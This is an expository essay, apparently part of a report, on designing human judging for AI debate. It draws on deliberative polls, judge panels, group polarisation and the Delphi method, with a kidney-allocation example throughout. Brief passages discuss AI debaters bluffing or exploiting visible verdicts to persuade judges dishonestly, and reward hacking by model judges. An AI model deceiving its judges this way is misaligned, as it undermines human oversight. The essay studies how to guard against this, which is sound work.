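Nearly all the evidence about the number of rounds comes from questions with known answers, and most of it comes from model judges. The problems with turn order, length and rhetoric probably carry over to moral debates, because none of them depends on there being a right answer. Rebuttal should also still expose false claims where the dispute is about facts. The kidney debaters will disagree about life expectancy and the chance of another match, and a judge can check a reply about either.

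The kidney judge can't check in the same way whether six years of waiting outweigh fifteen extra years of life. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* warns that a model judge may be much worse at telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions. The first reply seems likely to help the kidney judge with the facts, but it is unknown whether any number of replies would bring her closer to her reflective verdict on the moral question.

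### When to stop

Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop, but made them pay for each extra round. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she asked to continue. One more round cost as much as lowering that probability from about 83% to 80%. The rule rewards her for continuing only as long as she expects to learn enough. It can't work for the kidney case, because p requires a correct answer.

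A designer can instead stop adding rounds when new arguments change no more verdicts than would change without them. After each round, every judge privately records which patient she would choose and how confident she is. A comparison group that has read the same debate so far rereads the latest round instead of seeing a new one, then answers again after the same interval. When judges who read the new round reverse their verdicts no more often than the comparison group does, further rounds are probably not worth adding.

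The verdicts should be private because debaters who see them can tailor their speeches to the judge. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters could see the judge's probabilities. This helps a debater address the judge's doubts, but it also shows a dishonest debater which claims are persuading the judge.

Suppose a designer runs a pilot in which 300 judges read four rounds of the kidney debate, with a fresh comparison group of 300 for each new round. The results below are invented. The real changes column uses the slip formula from the discussion of repeated judging.

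| Round | Reversals after the new round | Reversals after rereading | Estimated real changes | Judges choosing the longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 8% | 19% | 52% |
| 3 | 15% | 7% | 9% | 55% |
| 4 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 55% |

The second round of rebuttal changed many judges' minds, and the third changed some. The fourth changed no more minds than rereading did, so the designer would use three rounds from then on.

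With 300 judges in each group, the one-point difference in the fourth round is uncertain by about four points either way, so the round may have changed a few minds. Before the pilot, the designer should decide the smallest difference that would matter and recruit enough judges to detect it.

If the reversal rate stays well above the baseline and judges keep moving towards whoever spoke last, another round will probably just move them back again. The designer should then change the turn order or the format instead of waiting for the verdicts to settle.

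Measuring judges' confidence can reveal effects that don't change their verdicts. If the fourth round moved confidence by 12 points on average and rereading moved it by only 5, the arguments would still be having an effect, even if few judges had switched patients. But rising confidence is not a sign of a better verdict. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after the session gained about twice as much confidence from consultancy as from debate.

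This rule shows when judges have stopped changing their verdicts, but they may have stopped because they are tired of reading or because the debaters never raised the most important consideration. Asking for a verdict after every round could also make judges reluctant to abandon an answer they have already given. To check for this, the designer can have another 300 judges read all three rounds and answer only once. If 65% of them choose the patient who has waited longer, compared with 55% of those who answered after every round, the repeated questions have probably kept some judges from changing their answers.

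Once the designer has used the pilot to choose a number of rounds, giving every judge that number is safer than letting each judge stop when she feels sure. If judges do control the length, a judge who has just changed her verdict should read one more round, so that the side she abandoned can respond. The designer should also repeat the pilot after training the debaters on the verdicts, because they may have learned to bluff, which could make a reply necessary where it wasn't before.

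## Deliberative polls

Participants in a deliberative poll get much more help than a debate judge, who has to work from what two advocates tell her. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, proposed the method in a magazine article in 1988, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation projects. Organisers have since run enough of these polls to show how far opinions move when ordinary people get time and information, and whether the changes last.

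### How a poll works

The best-documented example is America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure.

1. **Sample.** NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample of registered voters from its national panel. Of the 526 who came, 523 finished.
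2. **First survey.** Before seeing any material, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).
3. **Briefing.** They then received the main arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked these for balance and accuracy.
4. **Small groups.** The organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators, trained to hide their own views, tried to make sure that each group considered both sides.
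5. **Questions to experts.** Each group agreed on questions for panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers.
6. **Final survey.** Participants answered the original questions again in private. Nobody had to vote by show of hands, and the groups did not have to agree.
7. **Control group.** Another 844 people from the same panel answered both surveys but got no briefing and took part in no discussion.

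Like judges who answer twice with nothing new to read, the control group shows how much opinion would have moved anyway.

Participants had little time to reflect on each proposal because the weekend had to cover so many. If each of the five subject areas had two 90-minute sessions, one in small groups and one with experts, that makes 15 hours, or about 19 minutes per proposal.

### What the final survey stands for

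Fishkin claims that the final survey shows what the public would think about an issue under good conditions for considering it. This is close to the idea of a reflective verdict. Researchers who study these polls have a term for the ideal, the full-consideration attitude, which is the view a person would hold with unlimited information and thought. If A is a person's present rating on a scale from 0 to 1 and A* is her full-consideration rating, they define how appropriate her present view is as

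1 − |A − A*|

A judge deciding who should get a kidney who rates the younger patient's claim at 0.6, but would rate it at 0.4 on full consideration (A*), scores 0.8. But nobody can observe A*, so nobody can calculate the score. The claim that a poll moves people closer to A* therefore rests on the argument that people who have heard both sides and checked the facts should see better what follows from their own values. That argument is plausible, but the polls can't confirm it.

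A poll also measures something slightly different from what a debate designer wants to know, because it estimates how opinion in a whole population would divide. If support for the patient who has waited longer rose from 40% to 55% in a poll on the kidney case, the hospital would learn which choice an informed public prefers, but the designer would still not know whether any particular judge had reached her own reflective verdict.

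### How opinions changed in Dallas

Fishkin and his co-authors classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of Democrats started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most of each party leaned the same way as its extreme members. The average Democrat and the average Republican ended the weekend closer together on 22 of the 26. Compared with the control group, which barely changed, the parties converged significantly on 20 proposals, including one where they ended up on the same side without the gap shrinking much.

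The table gives average ratings before and after the weekend for six of the proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.1 to 4.7 | 3.8 to 2.3 |
| Make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to stay | 3.3 to 2.4 | 7.9 to 5.3 | 4.7 to 2.9 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 to 8.6 | 4.2 to 6.2 | 2.9 to 2.4 |
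| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 to 6.3 | 3.3 to 2.6 | 5.1 to 3.8 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 to 3.5 | 2.7 to 1.4 | 4.1 to 2.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 to 7.9 | 3.5 to 3.0 | 4.6 to 5.0 |

Some of these changes are very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and the share of Democrats who supported the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21%. Support for the trade agreement rose in both parties and support for the bond fell in both, so participants weren't simply moving towards the middle. Across the polarised proposals, they moved left on average in four subject areas and right on the economy.

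Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals, and the difference from the control group was significant on all of them. The comparison is needed because someone at the end of a scale can only move inwards, so noise alone would make such people look more moderate in both groups.

A slant in the material is harder to rule out. On immigration, opinion shifted clearly towards sympathy for refugees and undocumented immigrants. That may be what people conclude when they hear both sides, or the case for restriction may have come across badly that weekend. More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This is reassuring about the moderators but less so about the briefing, because participants would not easily notice that a good argument was missing from it. Comparing participants with the control group doesn't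 show whether the briefing was slanted, because the control group never read it.

### A year later

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups through the 2020 presidential election. They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarised proposals into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. Ten months after the weekend, participants had moved much of the way back to their starting positions. Some difference remained, but it seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group. The later surveys did not include the proposals, so participants' opinions on them after a full year are unknown.

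Voting showed the opposite pattern. In October 2020, people in the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual election result. Participants preferred him by 28.2 points.

The researchers' explanation is that the weekend made participants more interested in politics. Participants were more likely than the control group to follow the campaign closely, to think their own political opinions were worth listening to, and to know which parties controlled the House and the Senate. This last difference was absent at the end of the weekend and appeared only in the ten-month survey, which suggests that participants had kept learning on their own.

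The evidence for greater engagement is fairly good, but the size of the voting gap is puzzling. Fishkin and colleagues estimated how much the weekend affected votes by changing people's policy views. Those changes raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 among people whose scores began in the middle range. Widening a lead by 24 points would require about 12 in every 100 voters to switch from Trump to Biden, so most of the gap needs some other explanation.

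Dropout doesn't seem to explain the result, because the two groups stayed about as similar as they were at the start. The groups also began with nearly identical views of people who strongly disagreed with them, and did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. Even so, people willing to give up a weekend to discuss politics could differ from others in ways these questions missed. The evidence on turnout is weaker than the evidence on candidates. Participants in the middle range were 6.4 points more likely to say they would vote than similar people in the control group, but the standard error was 4.5 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

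An exercise can have a lasting effect on a judge's engagement with an issue without permanently changing her opinion. A judge choosing which patient should get a kidney could spend the next year reading about organ allocation and trust her own opinion more than she used to, yet go back to the patient she first chose. A debate designer who asks only whether the exercise had a lasting effect on her will find that it did, and miss that the change in her choice didn't last.

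Fishkin and colleagues aren't troubled by the return to old opinions, at least when the purpose is to consult the public. They want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. Delayed judging rests on the opposite assumption. The follow-up can't show which assumption is right, because participants did not see the briefing again and may have forgotten the arguments or rejected them.

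### Later polls

Opinions held up better in a later edition of the project, which covered how the United States runs its elections. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room: Democratic Reform* gives results for just over 500 participants before, immediately after and about three months after they deliberated. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three.

| Proposal or goal | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the change left |
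|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters and counts | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |

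These percentages probably make deliberated opinion look more durable than it is. The lab's report covers only policy changes that were still significant after three months relative to the control group, so it omits any proposal on which opinion fully reverted. The two largest changes it reports had also shrunk by about half. The contrast with Dallas may come from the shorter gap, the subject or this selection.

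In July 2024, more than 400 young people took part in America in One Room: The Youth Vote, and the organisers surveyed them again before and after that year's election. Siu's conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, reports "some persistent opinion changes" and a greater likelihood of voting. On social media regulation, one of the topics, participants became more aware of the trade-offs in using AI to moderate content and continued to prefer education to restrictions on young users. But the abstract gives no figures and mentions no control group, so it adds little to the evidence on how long opinions last.

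The poll on elections took place by video on Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform, which automates the running of small groups. Organisers have used the platform in several countries, with up to 1,000 people in 104 groups at once. Such software could make moderated discussion affordable for a debate designer. The results on elections show that discussions on the platform can lead to large changes. Finding out whether it moderates as well as a person does would require assigning groups at random to the platform or a human moderator.

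### Information or discussion?

A designer who can't run the whole procedure will want to know which part changes people's minds. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury, a small panel that hears evidence and then discusses it, on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer suggest that much deliberation happens inside people's heads, as they take in evidence and argue with themselves.

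This would be good news for anyone whose judges read alone, but it comes from one jury, which received the information before discussing it. Jurors who were going to change their minds may already have done so before the discussion began. Discussion might have looked more important if it had come before the information.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, dealt with the problem of order by randomising it. In 2002 they brought together 133 people from the New Haven area for a weekend to consider whether the local airport should expand its passenger service and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Half of the small groups discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue-sharing first. Everyone answered the survey before the weekend, after the first session and at the end.

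The survey in the middle is the clever part. By then everyone had accepted the invitation, received the briefing, chatted about the issues at home and spent time with their group. The only systematic difference between the halves was which issue they had just deliberated. So the effect of the session on revenue-sharing is

average view of those who have deliberated it − average view of those who haven't yet

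The formal sessions accounted for much of the total change in opinion on revenue-sharing, but not on the airport, where opinion had also changed. Farrar and colleagues suggest that deliberation has larger effects on less prominent issues. People had already heard and talked about the airport a great deal, according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*.

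The 2021 paper on America in One Room cites this experiment and one other as evidence that people who only receive information hardly change their opinions. The airport result doesn't support a claim that strong. The experiment separates the effect of the formal sessions from that of everything before them, but it can't separate the effect of information from that of discussion, because each session combined small-group talk with questions to a panel of experts.

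A debate designer can use the same method without recruiting judges solely as controls. Half of the judges would discuss the kidney case first and half an unrelated question, perhaps about school admissions, and all of them would give verdicts on both at the midpoint. If 55% of those who had discussed the kidney case chose the longer wait, compared with 43% of those who had only read about it, the effect of the discussion would be about 12 percentage points. Each half serves as the other's control group. The second question has to be unrelated because discussing it could otherwise change views on the first.

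### Whether reasons and choices fit together

Counting changed opinions doesn't measure whether people reason better. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024), in *How Deliberation Happens*, tried to measure that directly in 19 deliberative forums. For each pair of people, their Deliberative Reason Index compares how far the two agree about the considerations that matter with how far they agree about what to do. For example, two kidney judges who both think waiting time matters most should tend to choose the same patient, and two who disagree about what matters should tend to choose different patients. A group scores higher the more closely the two levels of agreement match.

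The index rose during deliberation in the vast majority of the forums. Group building, meaning early activities that help a group settle its own norms for discussion, made the biggest difference, and it mattered most for complex subjects. *How Deliberation Happens* also reports that, without group building, a planned direct impact on policy could impede reasoning about complex issues. If the same holds for debate judges, telling them that their verdicts will train an AI system might not make them think better, though nobody seems to have tested this.

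An index like this appeals to a debate designer because it needs no answer key. But judges who share a prejudice can score high as long as their choices follow from it, just as their verdicts can be stable. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025), a later article on the same index, raises a different objection, that the 2024 study concentrated on how reasoning improved and overlooked what might make it worse.

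*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, though the link depended on how the researchers defined a good argument.

### Do the groups distort opinion?

Critics of deliberation think that talking in groups often makes opinions worse. Sunstein (2009) describes an experiment in which French citizens met in small groups to discuss their president and American foreign aid. They tended to like the president and distrust the United States. After talking, they liked him more and distrusted the Americans much more. Sunstein gives two main reasons. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so its members hear a lopsided case. People also compare themselves with the others and adjust their views to fit in.

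Fishkin and his collaborators reply that deliberative polls remove both causes. The briefing and moderators supply arguments the group might not come up with, random assignment mixes people with different views, and the private survey means nobody has to reveal a final opinion. Researchers who run these polls, including Fishkin, tested this reply by pooling data from 21 polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. This gave them 2,601 group-issue pairs.

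They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured three ways a group could go wrong. Below, m₁ and m₂ are the group's average opinion before and after, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how spread out its opinions are.

- **Homogenisation**, in which members become more alike, is s₁ − s₂.
- **Polarisation**, in which the group moves further towards the side it began on, is m₂ − m₁ if the group started above 0.5, and m₁ − m₂ if it started below.
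- **Domination**, in which the group moves towards its socially advantaged members (men, the better educated and the better off), is m₂ − m₁ if those members started above the group's average, and m₁ − m₂ if they started below.

If social pressure drove the changes, all three should be clearly positive on average and occur in well over half of the cases.

| Distortion | Average size | How often it occurred |
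|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

The ranges for domination cover gender, education, income and all three combined. The average participant moved by 0.20, a fifth of the scale, so the averages aren't small because people kept their opinions. Groups became slightly more alike, but they moved away from their initial side a little more often than towards it. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and on gender, education and income separately, the advantaged moved slightly further. Siu also concludes, in an essay on inequality, that when organisers structure the discussion to be fair, differences in skill and status don't turn into differences in influence.

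This is strong evidence against the idea that group discussion always pushes people to extremes, but weaker evidence for the researchers' preferred reading, that participants were weighing the merits. Suppose a slanted briefing moved every group towards the same answer. Groups that began on the other side would seem to moderate, groups that began on the favoured side would seem to polarise, and the average could still be near zero.

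Noise also affects the measures. If a group's first average is above 0.5 partly by chance, its next one will tend to be lower, which counts as moderation and could hide a little real polarisation.

The pooled results cover only deliberative polls. Other kinds of group sometimes show strong homogenisation, particularly when their members must reach a consensus. The researchers attribute this difference to the polls' private surveys, the absence of a joint decision and the random mixing of participants. These explanations are sensible, but few experiments have varied such features one at a time. A panel of debate judges that has to agree on a winner would lack at least one of these protections.

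### What debate judges would not have

The most obvious difference is effort. By the estimate above, 523 people spent about 15 hours each in sessions in Dallas, or more than 160 person-hours for each of the 47 proposals. A developer might spend that much on a few important questions, but not on the thousands of verdicts needed for a reward predictor. A judge who reads one debate in half an hour has about as much time per question as each participant had. But she doesn't have the rest of the weekend, when participants got to know people who disagreed with them and could return to a point over dinner.

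She also has no moderator. If neither kidney debater mentions the hospital's promise about waiting time, nobody else is responsible for raising it. The debaters have a reason to raise whatever helps them win, so a good debate should bring out most of the important points. But an argument that is awkward for both sides may never come up.

The kidney case would also lack some of what changed minds in Dallas. Democrats who became less supportive of the $15 minimum wage had heard about local costs from people in other parts of the country, and Democrats worried about how much several of the other proposals would add to the national debt. They were learning facts about the policies' effects. A kidney judge who already has the medical facts has less to learn of this kind, and mostly has to decide how much weight to give them.

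The neutral briefing may be the hardest part to replace. A committee can check a summary of arguments about refugees because its members understand the subject as well as anyone does, and it could do the same for the kidney case. But where the AI systems know more than the people supervising them, no committee could tell whether a briefing was balanced, and the judge would have to rely on the debaters to correct each other.

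## Panels of judges: discussion or independent votes

A panel of three or more judges is another way to bring in other people, and it takes far fewer resources than a deliberative poll. After the judges have read the kidney debate, the designer can let them discuss it, collect their votes separately, or do both in either order. In a discussion, one judge can point out something the others missed, but one confident judge can also lead the others into a mistake. Separate votes prevent both.

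### Talking or voting after a factual debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* provides the most direct comparison, analysing 507 human verdicts. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds about unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as military research on printing living tissue. One defended a true statement and the other a false one. Before and after reading the debate, judges said which statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

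Some judges worked alone. Others gave a verdict after the debate and then joined a small online group chat. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Each judge then answered again in private. In a variant, each judge chatted with two language models the researchers had assigned to opposite sides.

To study voting, the researchers took people who had already judged the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and counted the verdicts they had given before any discussion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

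| Procedure | Who gets the score | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | Each person | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Discussion among people | Each person | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two models | Each person | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Majority vote of three | Each group | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | Each group | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

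Voting produced the largest gains, as the researchers conclude, at about 19 points. But the voting groups started lower than the people who talked to each other, and ended up within about three points of them. Weighted voting led simple voting by two groups out of 72. The voting scores also measure a group's decision, while the discussion scores measure each person's own verdict. A fairer test would compare the same people's majority vote before and after discussion.

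Talking to other people did not improve the verdicts judges already held. During the chat, 4.7% of judges switched to the right answer and 5.5% switched away from it. About one judge in ten changed sides, compared with 22% during the debate. The lack of improvement is a firmer result than the small gain from chatting with models, which could easily be due to chance.

This may be weak evidence about moral questions. The chats were short, and the participants had all read the same debate on a subject they knew little about, so they had few facts to offer one another. Someone judging who should get a kidney might have a brother on dialysis, or a view of what waiting lists are for that nobody else on the panel had considered. On the other hand, someone who knows the answer to a factual question can often prove it to the others, which is harder to do with a moral question. The researchers left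 out questions without known answers because a change of belief on those would not show that anyone's judgment had improved.

### What a vote adds

A majority vote can improve accuracy by simple arithmetic. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. With p at 57.6%, the accuracy of a single judge after a debate, the formula gives 61%. The voting groups achieved 62.5%, which is close enough that their success needs no deeper explanation.

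| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 7 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 29% |
| 57.6% | 61% | 66% |
| 70% | 78% | 87% |

The first row supports Irving and Askell's warning that a majority vote can strengthen bad judgment as well as good. If most people favour younger patients for a reason they would reject on reflection, a panel of seven will reach the biased verdict more often than one judge would.

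In the kidney case, judges may also disagree even after full reflection. If 60% of people would favour the patient with the longer wait, 35% of randomly chosen panels of three will favour the younger patient, even when every judge gives her reflective verdict. The designer should therefore keep the individual votes. A reward predictor can learn from a two-to-one split that the question is contested, but recording only the winner makes the panel look unanimous.

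Weighting votes by confidence means adding up the judges' confidence on each side. If two judges choose the younger patient with confidence of 40 and 45, and a third, with confidence of 90, chooses the patient who has waited longer, the third judge's choice wins by 90 to 85. This makes sense if confident judges are right more often. In the science debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those with confidence of 75 or more.

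Nobody has shown the same for moral verdicts, and there is some reason to doubt it. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate controversial actions, and those who gave extreme ratings were typically more confident than those in the middle. Weighting verdicts by confidence would therefore give extra influence to people with extreme opinions, whether or not they had reflected on them.

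### Panels made of language models

Human panels are expensive, so a developer may want language models to judge instead. The science-debate experiments also tested panels of three and seven models. The researchers instructed each model to start from either a true or a false general belief about the topic, and split every panel as evenly as possible between the two. The models read a debate, gave verdicts, and then discussed the question over three rounds.

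In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their verdict during discussion 25.1% of the time, against 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. Some of this could be a response to argument, since a judge in the minority hears two opponents and no allies. In these panels, however, 25.8% of minority judges who started from the true belief abandoned the correct answer, while 17.7% of those who started from the false belief adopted it, the reverse of what we would expect if good arguments were driving the changes. The difference is only suggestive, because it could be due to chance after allowing for how confident the judges were.

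Requiring agreement also lowered accuracy, from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of the drop came from panels where two of the three judges had started from the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, so one mistaken judge sometimes persuaded the other two.

Discussion helped only when the judges differed from one another. The researchers built diverse panels from five models and gave each judge a different persona. Diverse panels of seven judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion, while panels of seven identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the diverse panels, mistaken minority judges switched to the majority's verdict more often than correct ones did (27.8% against 11.1%).

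The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so we can't tell which change mattered. They also didn't try having diverse panels vote without discussion, which might have brought the same benefit. The judges held false beliefs because a prompt told them to, so a model that sticks to its verdict may only be following instructions. This makes the results a poor guide to how stubborn people would be.

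### The case for discussion

Discussion did better than independent answers in another setting. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, had a live crowd answer general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed each question for one minute in groups of five and agreed on an answer. Averaging the answers from a handful of groups gave a better estimate than averaging those from thousands of individuals.

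The method combines discussion within groups with independence between them. Members of a group can share what they know and discard a wild guess, while a mistake that arises in one group's discussion can't spread to the others. A designer with fifteen kidney judges could do this by splitting them into five separate groups of three instead of holding one discussion with all fifteen.

However, the experiment used numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions cancel out. A group choosing between two patients cannot combine partial knowledge in this way. Navajas, Niella and colleagues also limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where the group's choice is easy to check and nobody has a motive to vote strategically.

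The 2019 experiment moved to moral questions, with 3,288 people in one study and 582 in another. Participants rated actions such as ending a pregnancy after 20 weeks from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable), and rated their confidence. They then discussed each case in groups of three for up to two minutes. They wrote down a shared rating if all three could accept one, and an X if not. Finally, everyone rated the case again individually.

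Many groups had large disagreements to resolve, because 34% to 56% of people, depending on the case, had chosen 0 or 10. Groups were more likely to agree when the people at the two ends were unsure of themselves and the person in the middle was confident, whom the researchers call a "confident gray". The person in the middle also had the most influence on the shared rating, which suggests that groups were using a mediator rather than following a majority.

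Agreement was also associated with some change in private views. In groups that agreed, the first rating of the person at one end helped to predict the final rating of the person at the other end. In groups that failed to agree, it had no detectable influence. But nobody assigned groups to succeed or fail, so the groups that agreed may just have had members who were easier to persuade.

Mediation is also less useful for a choice that has no middle. Three people who rate an action 0, 5 and 10 can settle on 5, but three judges choosing which of two patients gets a kidney have no compromise available. A designer could have them discuss how strong each patient's claim is on a scale, then vote separately on who gets the kidney. Even then, a rating that all the judges accept may not be what any of them would conclude on reflection.

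### When groups become more extreme

Discussion can also polarise a panel, moving it further towards the side it began on. Sunstein gives two causes, which began as competing explanations. The first is that the arguments people raise mostly favour the popular view. If each member knows a few reasons for that view, but not the same few, talking gives everyone new ones. The second is that people compare themselves with others, and like to hold the approved opinion at least as strongly as those around them. For example, a judge rates the younger patient's claim at 55 out of 100 and thinks herself quite sympathetic, then raises her rating when she learns that the others said 65.

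Psychologists separated the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of knowing what others think. They gave some people the arguments of others without saying how many people held each view, and told other people only what views the group held. Opinions became more extreme in both cases. In *Group Polarization*, Isenberg (1986) pooled the experiments and concluded that both processes operate, but that arguments usually have the larger effect.

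A debate should reduce the part of the shift that comes from arguments, because both sides have already made their case before the judges talk. It does not reduce the part that comes from judges comparing their views with those of the others. A judge can hear the best possible case for the waiting list and still shift towards the younger patient on learning that everyone else has chosen her.

Polarisation is far from inevitable, as the pooled results from deliberative polls also showed. In the moral discussions that Navajas and colleagues studied, group averages became more extreme 41.1% of the time and less extreme 42.5% of the time. Moves towards the middle were also larger, at about 1.5 points compared with 1.1. Groups that reached agreement were more likely to become moderate, but less so when their opinions were lopsided. For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10, their average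 is 6.3, but if they all adopt the median view, it rises to 9.

### Do groups judge dilemmas differently?

Discussion might also push verdicts in one moral direction, whatever the group's starting point. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) reported in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* that groups made more utilitarian judgments about dilemmas than individuals did, meaning they were more willing to accept breaking a moral rule to benefit more people. The details here come from the doctoral thesis that contains the study, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021).

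The first experiment had 73 participants in 16 groups. Each person privately read 16 stories in which someone broke a moral rule for the greater good, and rated how acceptable each decision was from 1 to 7. In one story, a journalist suppresses evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. The groups then had three minutes to discuss each of eight stories and agree on a rating. Afterward, everyone privately rated all 16 again.

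Groups rated the decisions as more acceptable than their members had beforehand. The members' private ratings did not stay higher afterwards, as they should have if the discussion had convinced them. Keshmirian concludes that people consented to group verdicts they did not necessarily accept themselves.

She attributes the shift to stress. Breaking a moral rule feels bad, and people who share responsibility for a decision may feel less anxious about it and expect to regret it less. In a second experiment, conducted online, participants were less anxious during and after the discussion. But the team did not vary anxiety to test whether it changed verdicts, and had not included the stress explanation in the hypotheses it recorded in advance. People may also have returned to their first ratings because they remembered them and wanted to be consistent.

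Two other projects complicate this explanation. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* used a statistical model to separate how much people cared about consequences, how much they cared about moral rules, and how reluctant they were to act at all. Groups cared more about consequences than individuals did, and no less about rules. If shared responsibility had made rule-breaking easier to bear, groups should have cared less about rules. The result fits better with the idea that discussion draws attention to outcomes. That attention may not come from reflection, though, since groups may discuss the number of people saved simply because it is the easiest thing to agree about.

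Two preregistered studies in Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* found evidence against any utilitarian shift in groups. Each of the ten dilemmas had one option that served the greater good and one that followed the rule, and participants rated how acceptable and how morally required each option was. In groups, they rated both options as more acceptable and less required. Group members seemed to be looking for something that nobody would object to.

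This could explain the earlier finding. Keshmirian and colleagues asked only whether the rule-breaking decision was acceptable, so a group that had become more tolerant of everything would have looked more utilitarian. But this explanation doesn't easily account for the statistical model's results, and Germar also found that later private judgments changed, which the earlier study did not find.

The evidence doesn't establish whether groups become more utilitarian, let alone whether they do so by reflecting, but a designer still has to allow for the possibility that they do. In the kidney case, a more utilitarian panel would tend to favour the younger patient, who stands to gain twenty-five years rather than ten. If group verdicts favour her more than private ones do, the difference may come from judging in a group rather than from anything the debaters argued.

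Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six language models, alone and in groups, and found a similar shift toward utilitarian judgments. Models presumably don't feel anxiety that being in a group could relieve, so something other than reduced stress must be able to cause the shift.

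### The Delphi method

The Delphi method lets people exchange reasons without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts who might otherwise defer to the most senior person in the room. For the kidney case it would work like this:

1. Each judge reads the debate alone, chooses a patient and writes a few sentences explaining why.
2. A coordinator removes the names, merges duplicate reasons and sends the list to everyone, often with a count of the verdicts.
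3. Each judge reads the list, answers again in private, and can reply to any of the reasons.
4. The coordinator repeats the exchange once or twice, or until few verdicts change.
5. The panel's result is the majority of the final private verdicts, or the median if the judges gave ratings.

When judges share reasons anonymously, a judge can still learn from someone with experience of dialysis, but she doesn't know whether a reason came from a surgeon or a student. Judges also can't dominate by talking more, and they don't have to defend an earlier answer in front of the others.

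Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure. A judge who sees that six of seven colleagues chose the younger patient may follow them without reading their reasons. The designer can avoid this by sending out the reasons without the count, but the coordinator must then make sure the length of each side's list doesn't reveal it. The coordinator also has a good deal of power over the wording, and judges can't get quick answers to their questions.

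The evidence for the Delphi method comes from questions whose answers can be checked. Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed it in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi panels did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. They also did better than a simple combination of first answers in twelve of sixteen studies. In most of these experiments, though, participants saw only numbers, not reasons, so the experiments tested a reduced version of the procedure described here.

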